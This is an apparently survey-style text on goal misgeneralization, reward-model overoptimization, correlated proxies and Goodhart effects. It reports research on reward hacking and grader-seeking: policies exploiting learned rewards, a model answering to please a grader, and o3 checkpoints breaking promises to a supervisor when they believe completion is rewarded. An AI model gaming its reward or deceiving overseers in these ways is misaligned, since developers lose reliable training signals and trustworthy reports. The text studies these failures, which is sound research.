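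An agent that ignores the coin still often hits it by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it.

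Armstrong and colleagues then let their own algorithm explore 50 of the new levels without reward. It produced two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person chose the correct one, which took one bit of feedback, and further training on it raised the success rate to 71.70%.

"The end of the level" is ambiguous, because the agent might have been heading right or heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it in all 114 trials. Their training method uses an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall and hardly changed when the coin was visible. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, moving right and reaching the wall respectively.

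Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But breaking the correlation a little does not always help as much. In a maze where the target was a piece of cheese near the upper right corner, agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large area.

Shah and colleagues describe a case in which the training data did contain enough information to distinguish the goals. An agent earned reward for collecting apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and so collected fewer apples. It had never received reward for shields, but collecting them whether or not monsters were present had lost it little reward in training.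 Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved as intended.

The same thing can happen without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten example arithmetic dialogues, each with exactly two unknown variables. When the user asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, the model replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user supplied that value.

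### Colour, shape and chance

Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to pursue a substitute goal instead of the true one if the substitute is simpler, if the network's inductive bias favours it, or if the agent encounters it more often. They trained an agent that earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons that showed its inventory.

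They also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and attribute the preference to agents detecting the target through one particular colour channel of the image. Which channel an agent uses is arbitrary, and repeating the same training with a different random seed could change the preference, so the 89% result may not reflect a general preference for colour over shape.

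### Preferences of 108 maze agents

Chance can decide which feature an agent pursues, but Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found a good deal of regularity by training many agents on related goals. Each agent saw an image of a small maze, earned a reward of 1 for reaching an object and lost 0.1 on every other step. The objects combined three colours with four shapes. The researchers trained twelve agents on one object each, then trained eight copies of each agent, one on each of eight objects. This gave another 96 agents, or 108 in all.

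Every test maze contained two objects. Four colours and six shapes, some of them new to the agents, make 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first, if any.

Training had given these agents no reason to rank one unfamiliar object above another, so their choices could have been chaotic. To test this, Brown and Young fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each agent's choices on three quarters of the pairs, which gave each object a score. On the remaining pairs, the scores predicted the favoured object 89.73% of the time on average. This average also includes 190 further agents, many of which had some practice in choosing because they trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. It excludes pairs in which the agent's preference was weaker than ten percentage points.

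Shape usually outweighed colour, the opposite of the earlier result with the yellow gem. Crosses had the strongest influence and the colour black the weakest. Brown and Young connect this preference for shape with a known tendency of convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network they used, to classify objects by shape. Together, the two results suggest that the ranking depends on the network, the images and the available alternatives, and that neither colour nor shape always takes priority.

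An agent trained on one object and then on another also kept valuing the first object's features, even if the second had none of them. If the two objects shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the second object's new feature gained much less than it would have without the shared one.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences, latent policy gradients, replaces the real network of 4.8 million parameters with a simulated learner that has only ten adjustable numbers, w. A vector φ describes each object, with one entry for each of the four colours and six shapes. An entry is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 otherwise. The learner's value for an object is

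v = φ·Sw,

where S is a table of numbers that is the same for all agents. It determines how fast each feature gains value and how much training on one feature changes the value of others. In a maze with objects A and B, the probability of reaching A first is

exp(v_A)/(exp(v_A) + exp(v_B) + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither object.

The simulation then trains the learner by repeatedly adjusting w to increase the sum of the probability of reaching the goal and a bonus of strength τ for unpredictable behaviour. If the goal is the only object in the maze, every adjustment has the direction Sᵀφ, and the adjustments stop when v reaches 1/τ. A second stage of training starts from the w that the first stage produced. Finally, an outer search chooses S, τ and a common starting value for w, 57 numbers in total, so that the simulated choices match those of the real agents as closely as possible.

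The fitted value of τ is about 0.70, so a fully trained goal has a value of 1.43 and the learner reaches it 81% of the time. Suppose w starts at zero and the learner trains on a red cross until w stops changing. With the fitted S, a blue cross then has a value of 0.90 and a red ring has a value of 0.35. In a maze with both, the learner reaches the blue cross first in 50% of episodes, the red ring first in 29% and neither in 21%.

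If the learner next trains on a blue ring, the ring's value rises to 1.43, but the red cross keeps a value of 1.21. Training changes w only as much as the new goal requires, and in a direction that hardly affects the old one. This is the persistence that Brown and Young observed. If the second goal is a blue cross instead, its value is already 0.90 and can rise by only another 0.54, so the colour blue gains little. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

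The table compares the method with simpler alternatives. Loss is the average KL divergence between observed and predicted outcomes, and accuracy is the share of clear preferences predicted correctly.

| Prediction method | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 87.7% |
| The same, ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 87.1% |
| The same, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 77.3% |
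| All outcomes equally likely | 0.368 | – |
| Separate scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 | – |

The accuracy of latent policy gradients falls to 79.0% when the calculation leaves out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Knowing all the goals an agent trained on improves the predictions considerably, but also knowing their order adds little, although order had clear effects in some cases.

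Brown and Young measured these accuracies on the same agents they used to fit the 57 numbers, but overfitting seems minor, because the loss on held-out training sequences was only 0.153. When they fitted the numbers to agents trained in one stage, the method still predicted the choices of agents trained in two. Its loss was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for equal probabilities.

Fitting S requires data from trained agents, so the method cannot rank features that were not in any of the experiments. Brown and Young also used only one kind of network, one training algorithm and one random seed per agent. The large number of related agents partly makes up for the single seed, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that some individual preferences would change if the agents were retrained.

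### Contests between text features

A 2026 study examined the same question for language. In the training set, all the code contained Spanish text and all the prose was in English, so a classifier trained to separate the two could use either the language or the presence of code. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, the classifier used the language.

The study covered 37 features, from writing in capitals to lying. These formed 663 usable pairs, and each pair allowed two contests, one for each direction of the correlation, for a total of 1,326. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Some classifiers came from fine-tuning the whole model, and others were probes, simple linear classifiers that read the model's internal activations without changing the model.

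The researchers could predict most results from a single number for each feature, its strength. The difference between two features' strengths gives the expected log-odds in favour of the stronger one, just as a difference in rewards does in the Bradley–Terry model. When the researchers held out each pair and estimated strengths from the others, they correctly predicted the winner in 92.4% of pairs for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probing.

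For probes, a short calculation explains why. Let the feature "Spanish" shift the average activations by a vector a, and "English" by −a. Let "code" shift them by b, and "prose" by −b. The training groups then lie at a + b and −(a + b), and a simple probe measures position along a + b. Spanish prose lies at a − b, so its score is

(a − b)·(a + b) = |a|² − |b|².

The probe therefore relies on whichever feature shifts the activations more. This rule explained the fine-tuned classifiers' behaviour much less well. Probing and fine-tuning also ranked the features rather differently.

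Language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies may therefore learn some other property that the lies in its training data happen to share. In a model with 27 billion parameters, all these features did better in fine-tuning, harmfulness most of all. In earlier tests with 21 of the features, reward models and DPO generally favoured the same features as the classifiers, which connects the ranking to learned objectives.

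Strength doesn't fully explain which feature wins, because reversing the correlation between two features sometimes changed the winner under fine-tuning. A classifier fine-tuned to separate confident, happy texts from hesitant, sad ones learned mood, but one fine-tuned to separate confident, sad texts from hesitant, happy ones learned confidence. The winner also changed between sycophancy and hedging. Such reversals were more common for features with similar effects on the activations, but the researchers found no rule that predicts them. The probes hardly ever showed reversals, as the calculation would suggest, because replacing b with −b leaves |a|² − |b|² unchanged.

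When two features were similar in strength, about 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave almost every text the same label. Retraining on the same data also sometimes changed which feature the classifier relied on.

An AI system carried out most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed its code in detail. The author thinks at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, but gives the overall account about an 80% chance of being right. The author worries most about the quality of the generated texts. The study also leaves open whether the ranking holds for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

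### The grader's approval

In reinforcement learning, a high score from the grader always fits the training signal, because that score is the reward. The grader is whatever scores the outputs, such as a reward model or a set of software tests. Developers could separate the coin from the end of the level in CoinRun by moving the coin, but correcting a grader does not separate its score from the reward, because it only changes which outputs score well. A policy can pursue the score itself only if it has some representation of the grader.

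In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research call a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. They give an example from late in training, in which a user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of metadata indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

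Such examples are hard to turn into a measurement, because a model may recognise a staged conflict as a test. Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs through training. They fine-tuned it on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents according to which graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python. If the model then wrote more comprehensions, it might be pleasing the grader, but it might also have inferred that users like them. The documents therefore also stated that another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the alternative, an explicit loop. A second copy of the model learned the opposite. The measure is

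grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the other party does.

A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader.

They applied this to checkpoints (intermediate versions) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), covers four checkpoints, three choices of coding style and 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the grader gap rose from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on short programming tasks but mixed on two of the four main task sets.

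In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards completion and a leadership that demands honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

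The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it was trained on any documents, so the large effect came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which made the model keep its promise. Good behaviour that depends on such a belief could disappear if the model came to believe that nobody was grading honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

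Differences between the documents about the grader and those about other parties could bias any single gap. They cannot easily explain the rise across checkpoints, which all learned from the same documents. If later checkpoints learned from documents better in general, the gaps between the other parties should also have grown. However, the evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks.

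Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models with known leanings. The average grader gap for comprehensions in the open model gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after another group trained it to cheat on software tests. Models that the researchers trained to please the grader or OpenAI's leadership showed the expected preferences. A model trained to please users did so on short tasks but leaned slightly towards the grader on the other three task sets. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader, but the result leaves some doubt about the method.

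A model might seek approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The measurement does not distinguish these cases. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* says current models probably seek approval for its own sake.

### Whether "goal" claims too much

A sceptic could argue that none of these systems has a goal. The CoinRun agent tends to move right, the maze agents tend to approach crosses, and listing such tendencies describes the systems completely. Some of the evidence supports this view. The CoinRun actor and critic favoured different things, so it is unclear which of them would hold the agent's goal. The agent that chased pictures of keys looks more like it was reacting to an image than pursuing an aim. Shah and colleagues' definition also allows several goals to fit the same behaviour.

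Brown and Young's scores predicted most of an agent's choices between some objects from its choices between others, which a bare list of observed tendencies could not do. Their result supports a fairly modest notion of a goal as a stable ranking of outcomes that carries over to new situations. It does not show that the agents plan or represent the objects as aims, since a network that moves towards whatever looks most like a cross would produce the same ranking.

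The reward-seeking experiments are harder to describe as a list of habits. The same checkpoint behaved differently depending on which party the documents associated with a preference, so no fixed habit of using comprehensions or keeping promises can explain the results. The list would have to include something like "does what it believes the grader rewards", which is effectively a goal. Højmark and colleagues limit the claim to the kinds of task they tested, because a model may seek approval in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

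*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* uses a stronger notion of a goal, as something the network represents internally. Behaviour alone cannot establish that a network has such goals, so researchers need tools that identify objectives inside trained models. The choice of notion matters most for predictions about more capable systems. Better planning need not change where an agent ends up if it only has a habit of moving right. But if the agent represents the end of the level as its goal and plans how to get there, better planning will help it get past obstacles that used to stop it, including any its developers put there on purpose.

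## Why a reward model with low test error can still produce a bad policy

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons from the same source as its training data, so the test does not measure how the model will score the new kinds of answers that a trained policy writes.

A learned reward can have low test error even though a policy optimised for it does badly under the true reward. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) calls this failure reward misidentification.

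### Robots trained on accurate rewards

Tien and colleagues used simulated robot arms that had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch on a person's arm. They made 324 recordings of varying quality by running an expert policy with anywhere from none to all of its actions replaced by random ones. They compared every pair of recordings, 52,326 in total, and labelled the one with the higher true reward as better. The test set contained 1,770 comparisons between 60 other recordings.

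| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success rate after training on the learned reward | Success rate after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad policy higher than the good one (277 versus 124 for feeding), so poor reinforcement learning does not explain these results.

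In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached from the front, so the signed distance between spoon and mouth predicted success almost as well as the absolute distance. The learned reward relied on the signed distance, so it kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth and went behind the person's head. In the reaching task, fast rotation was correlated with slightly higher reward in the data, so the learned reward gave rotation speed a small positive weight. The trained robot folded its arm and spun so far outside the usual range of speeds that even this small weight produced a large reward.

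Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint angles and speeds greatly improved the reaching policy. It did not help with feeding, because there the learned reward incorrectly used a causal feature, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

Training the reward model on more comparisons helped much more in some tasks than in others. As the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 7,140 and then 52,326, the success rate in the feeding task rose from 5.7% to 43.7% and then 60.3%, but in the scratching task it never exceeded 1.3%. In a running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, training on either of the two larger datasets largely corrected the learned reward.

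Tien and colleagues also compared rewards learned from error-free and noisy choices in the feeding task. They used EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of cases and ignores differences that cannot affect the best policy. On the training cases, the reward learned from noisy choices was closer to the true reward (0.136, compared with 0.165 for error-free choices). On the cases that policies reached during reinforcement learning, it was further from the true reward (0.164, compared with 0.130), so choosing the reward with the smaller distance on the training cases would have favoured the wrong one.

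### When training data are safe

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) ask which training distributions rule out such failures. They call a small average error combined with a large loss of true reward an error–regret mismatch. They define a training distribution as safe if every learned reward with an average error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L. The error is averaged over the training distribution and measured as a fraction of the true reward's range. Regret runs from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst.

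Every distribution that gives some probability to all possible cases is safe for a small enough ε. The reason is easiest to see with a single prompt. Suppose the policy chooses answer B although answer A is better by at least L. The learned reward must then score B at least as high as A, so its errors on the two answers must add up to at least L. These errors contribute at least

L × (the smaller of the two answers' probabilities)

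to the average error. If the average error is below L times the probability of the rarest answer, the policy cannot make such a choice.

This requirement is far too strict for practical use. If L is 0.1 and the rarest answer has a probability of one in a million, the average error must be below one ten-millionth of the reward's range. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens, so at least one of them has a probability of about 10^−47 or less. Fluri and colleagues prove a general bound for tasks with many steps, which also depends on the probability of the rarest case.

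In practice, developers have to accept some fixed average error. Many data distributions are then unsafe because they rarely include the choices that some bad policy makes. A learned reward can give these choices the highest score and still have a tiny average error if it is correct everywhere else.

Suppose one style of answer makes up a millionth of the training distribution and the learned reward overrates it by 10 points. This adds only 0.00001 points to the average error. If the mistake makes the style the highest-scoring one, a policy that maximises only the learned reward will use it every time. Test data are unlikely to reveal the problem, because a set of 100,000 comparisons contains 200,000 answers and there is an 82% chance that none of them is in this style.

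Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The training data may contain many harmful explanations that annotators rejected, but such explanations can come in many other languages and styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space.

Sometimes no training distribution is safe. Suppose the permitted error ε is 0.01 and there are 101 harmful styles that have no answers in common. Their shares of the data cannot add up to more than 100%, so at least one style has a share below 1%. A learned reward can give that style the highest score without exceeding ε. Collecting more examples of one style doesn't fix this, because raising its share lowers the share of other data.

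A KL penalty for departing from the reference policy makes rare answers harder, but not impossible, to exploit. Suppose the reference policy also uses the overrated style once in a million answers, and the learned reward is 10 points higher for that style than for all other answers, which score equally. Training then multiplies the style's relative probability by e^(10/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. The trained policy uses the style in about 2% of its answers if β = 1, and in 99.8% if β = 0.5.

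Even rarer answers need a larger error to become common, but that error adds less to the average error. Raising an answer's probability from p under the reference policy to about one half takes a lead of β × ln(1/p), which adds about p × β × ln(1/p) to the average error. For β = 1, a one-in-a-million answer needs a lead of 13.8 points and adds 0.000014. A one-in-a-trillion answer needs twice the lead but adds only 0.00000000003. Fluri and colleagues prove a corresponding theorem for RLHF, under which the data are unsafe if, for every prompt, the reference policy gives a sufficiently low probability to some bad answer. They expect real language models to meet this condition because they concentrate their probability on a tiny fraction of the possible answers.

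### How much the worst case matters

The definition of safety is strict, because a distribution is unsafe if even one harmful reward function fits it, however unlikely training is to produce that function. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how much their worst cases contribute to failures in practice. They regard their results as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

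The robot experiments show that ordinary training can produce rewards that are accurate on the test data but harmful to optimise. These rewards continued a trend from the training data into a range where it no longer held, rather than giving an arbitrary score to one isolated kind of behaviour. The worst-case theorems assume that a learned reward can change the score of a rare answer without affecting any other score, but in a real network the scores of different answers depend on shared features.

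If the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, this restriction can be strong enough to limit the policy's loss. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove an upper bound on the loss that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training prompts, so four times as many prompts roughly halve the bound. The theorem also assumes feature coverage, meaning that the training prompts reveal nearly all the directions in which the features of answers can vary. The part of any answer's features outside the revealed directions must shrink at least as fast as 1/n.

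However, Li and colleagues assume that the true reward is available for every answer to a training prompt. Their theorem concerns how well a policy trained with the correct reward on some prompts will do on others. It doesn't bound the harm from a wrong reward model, so it doesn't contradict the results of Fluri and colleagues. The assumption of correct rewards is so strong that, if the features vary in every direction and there are enough prompts, the policy recovers the true weights exactly, because the gradient is zero only at those weights.

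Collinearity weakens even this guarantee. For large n, the bound grows with the square root of

largest eigenvalue/(smallest positive eigenvalue)²,

where the eigenvalues measure how much the features vary among the policy's answers. If these eigenvalues were 1.999 and 0.001, as in the earlier example of quality and length, the ratio would be about two million. With uncorrelated features it would be 1. The correlated case would need about two million times as many prompts for the same bound.

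Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, study a two-layer reward model trained on noisy scores instead of comparisons. Each input is a list of independent, normally distributed numbers. The true reward depends on only one weighted sum of them, through a polynomial that cannot exceed some maximum. The model has to learn this weighted sum as a feature first, and then learn how the reward depends on it.

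A reward model with a small prediction error on familiar cases can still produce a bad policy. Higuchi and colleagues therefore weight each training case by e^(score/β), so that errors count most in the cases a policy pursuing the true reward would reach. A lower β lets the policy concentrate on better cases, but it also makes the fit depend on fewer examples. A case that scores five points higher than another counts 148 times as much when β = 1 and about 22,000 times as much when β = 0.5. As a result, only some values of β work well, and the range shrinks if the weights come from an imperfect reward model instead of the recorded scores.

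Weighting by recorded scores would not correct an overrated harmful style, because the few examples of that style would have low scores and so count even less. The favourable result depends mainly on the assumption that a single weighted sum determines the reward everywhere, so that common cases are informative about rare ones. That assumption may not hold for a language model whose harmful answers can take many unrelated forms.

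### Correlated proxies

A weaker assumption is that the learned reward correlates with the true reward on familiar behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines this assumption relative to a base policy, such as a language model before RLHF. A reward is a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions the base policy visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount elsewhere.

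A low mean squared error implies a high correlation. Let σ be the standard deviation of the true reward and s that of the learned reward, and suppose the mean squared error is at most εσ². Since the variance of the difference between the rewards cannot exceed the mean squared error,

σ² + s² − 2 × covariance ≤ εσ².

Twice the covariance is therefore at least (1 − ε)(σ² + s²), which is at least 2(1 − ε)σs. Dividing by 2σs gives r ≥ 1 − ε. If the error is 5% of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 0.95. For rewards learned from comparisons, this argument applies only within a single prompt, because comparisons determine the rewards for each prompt only up to an additive constant.

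Laidlaw and colleagues say that reward hacking occurs when optimising a proxy correlated with the true reward produces a policy that obtains less true reward than the base policy. Requiring this correlation excludes proxies that were never plausible, such as the negated true reward. The base policy is a natural threshold because developers whose optimised policy does worse would have been better off keeping the base policy.

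Their main theorem gives a minimum for the gain in true reward. With all gains measured from the base policy and in standard deviations,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in learned reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Here χ² measures the new policy's divergence from the base policy. To calculate it, divide the new policy's probability for each case by the base policy's, average this ratio over the cases that the new policy visits, and subtract 1. The table applies the formula to a policy that answers a single prompt and keeps only the answers with the highest learned rewards. It assumes that r is 0.95 and that the learned rewards are normally distributed under the base policy.

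| Answers the policy keeps | Gain in learned reward | χ² | Minimum gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best half | 0.80 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Best tenth | 1.75 | 9 | 0.86 |
| Best hundredth | 2.67 | 99 | −0.46 |

Stronger selection raises the guaranteed gain at first, but selecting the best hundredth of answers no longer guarantees an improvement. Whether the true reward falls at that point depends on the errors among the highest-scoring answers. If a policy always uses a style that the base policy uses in one answer in a million, χ² is about a million, and the learned reward would have to rise by more than 312 standard deviations to guarantee any improvement. If the base policy never uses the style, the theorem does not apply.

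The formula suggests subtracting a multiple of √χ² from the learned reward during training, with a smaller multiple when the correlation is higher. RLHF normally uses a KL penalty, which grows much more slowly for rare answers. For the one-in-a-million style, the KL divergence is only 13.8.

### Penalising states instead of actions

The usual KL penalty compares the probabilities that two policies give to each action. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare the policies' occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer to each prompt, but they can differ greatly over many steps.

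Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty from a broad class of action-based measures can guarantee an improvement in true reward. A simplified version of one of their proofs shows how a penalty on actions can be negligible while the outcome changes a lot. An agent starts in a good state, and at each step it may leave for a bad state from which it cannot return. The base policy has a 1% chance of leaving at each step, and a new policy has a 2% chance. The KL divergence between their actions in the good state is only 0.004, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the good state's share of the agent's discounted time falls from 50% to 34%. If the probabilities are 0.1% and 0.2% and the discount factor is 0.999, the divergence falls to 0.0004, but the good state's share still drops from 50% to 33%.

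In one simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward prioritized reducing the cost of insulin. One policy acted much like the base policy, usually giving only slightly less insulin, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

The frequencies of states are hard to calculate, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate them with a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. They tested the method in five environments. In traffic control, the proxy was the average speed of all cars, and the true reward fell as commuting times rose. Without a penalty, a controlled car stopped on a motorway slip road and blocked the cars behind it, which let traffic on the motorway move faster. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

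| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
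| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than its base policy. Training with the penalty on states and actions improved on the base policy in all five environments, most clearly in glucose control, where the usual penalty did not help. For the chatbot, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The χ² and KL penalties had similar medians, but the χ² penalty was more reliable. When another language model compared the trained chatbot's answers with the base policy's, the chatbot trained with the χ² penalty won 52% to 54% of the time across five runs, while the one trained with the KL penalty won 12% to 54% of the time.

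Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using the true reward, so these figures show each method at its best. Developers who know only the learned reward could not choose the strength this way, although the χ² penalty also worked over a wider range of strengths. Four of the five environments used a hand-written proxy, so only the chatbot experiment tests a learned reward directly.

Tien and colleagues had less success with a penalty. Like Laidlaw and colleagues, they used a discriminator to estimate how far the policy had moved from the training data, but the policy exploited the combined reward and did even worse. A discriminator is also learned, so it can be wrong on new cases. Laidlaw and colleagues retrained theirs as the policy changed and limited its contribution, which may explain part of the difference.

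### Unfamiliar prompts in language-model training

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) report similar problems in training language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. RLHF often became unstable or collapsed when they used prompts unfamiliar to the reward model, so they took prompts from the reward model's own training data. They also left out mathematics prompts, which had lowered accuracy on a competition test by 2%.

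Wang and colleagues compared reward models ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the smallest was right 92.0% of the time and the largest 95.2%. The policies trained with them differed more. With the smallest reward model, the policy raised its score by writing longer answers. With the largest, answer length was much more stable, and the policy did best on a chat benchmark that corrects for style. They add that the reward model with the highest RewardBench score does not always produce the best policy.

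Training with the smallest reward model needed several safeguards, including a KL penalty and a conversion of the rewards to a scale from −1 to 1, which kept a single badly overrated answer from dominating an update. The conversion extended stable training from 550 to 950 steps and raised the best score on the chat benchmark from 48.7 to 50.8. But the style-corrected score fell from 46.6 to 45.8, so the improvement may have come mostly from presentation.

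With the largest reward model, training was stable without any KL penalty. This fits the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues, in which a higher correlation requires a weaker penalty, although Wang and colleagues did not measure the correlation. The familiar prompts probably helped too. Even so, the 8-billion-parameter model specialised for reasoning fell from 66.3% to 45.5% accuracy on a test of following strict formatting instructions. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to a conflict between the qualities that the reward model scores highly and the literal constraints in the test.

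A larger reward network is not always safer. In one of Tien and colleagues' comparisons, the larger of two networks was closer to the true reward on the training data (an EPIC distance of 0.210 versus 0.233) but further from it on the cases the policy reached (0.707 versus 0.598). Those networks were tiny and learned only from the robot data, whereas Wang and colleagues built their reward models from pretrained language models. The advantage of their largest model may therefore come from what it learned in pretraining, not from its size alone.

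## What happens at the highest scores

An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so choosing the highest-scoring answers selects for error as well as quality. Whether stricter selection still improves the answers depends on how common very large errors are and whether they tend to occur in bad answers.

### Half the score

Suppose an answer's score is its true reward plus an independent error, and the true reward and error both follow the standard normal distribution. An answer that scores 4 might have a true reward of 4 and no error, or a true reward of 1 and an error of 3. Since true reward and error have the same distribution, they contribute equally to the score on average, so the expected true reward is half the score, or 2 in this case.

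Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for other variances. If both quantities are normal, independent and average zero, then

expected value = score × (variance of value)/(variance of value + variance of error).

Choosing the top scorer from more answers still improves the expected value in this case. The highest scorer among 100 answers has an expected score of 3.55 and an expected value of 1.77. Among 10,000 answers, these figures rise to 5.45 and 2.72. A perfect judge would find answers with expected values of 2.51 and 3.85, so the errors reduce the possible gain by 29% in both cases.

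### When large errors are not rare

Suppose the error instead has the density 2/(π(1 + x²)²), a rescaled Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Its mean is still 0 and its variance is still 1, so the correlation between score and value is still 0.71. But when x is large, the probability of an error above x falls only in proportion to 1/x³. The error is therefore heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. The tails of a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, fall at least exponentially fast.

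| Score | Expected value with normal error | Expected value with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the expected value peaks at a score of about 3 and then falls back towards 0, the average for all answers. To see why, suppose an answer scores 10, which could come from a value of 5 and an error of 5, or from a value of 0 and an error of 10. If both distributions are normal, the first combination is 72 billion times as likely as the second, because two moderately unusual numbers are far more probable than one extreme one. With the heavy-tailed error, the second is about 18,000 times as likely as the first. Scores above 10 also occur about once in 4,500 answers, compared with once in 1.3 trillion when both distributions are normal.

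*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the expected value of answers scoring above a threshold approaches the overall average as the threshold rises. The theorem requires that the error be independent of the value, that the error meet a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed, and that the value have a sufficiently lighter tail.

### Two meanings of Goodhart's law

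Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes several mechanisms behind it, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant.

Regressional Goodhart is regression to the mean. It occurs whenever the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. The tallest candidates will usually be good players, but not as good as their height suggests. Developers who know the variances can correct for this with Bayes' rule. In the example with normal distributions, they would halve every score, which corrects their expectations but does not change which answer ranks first.

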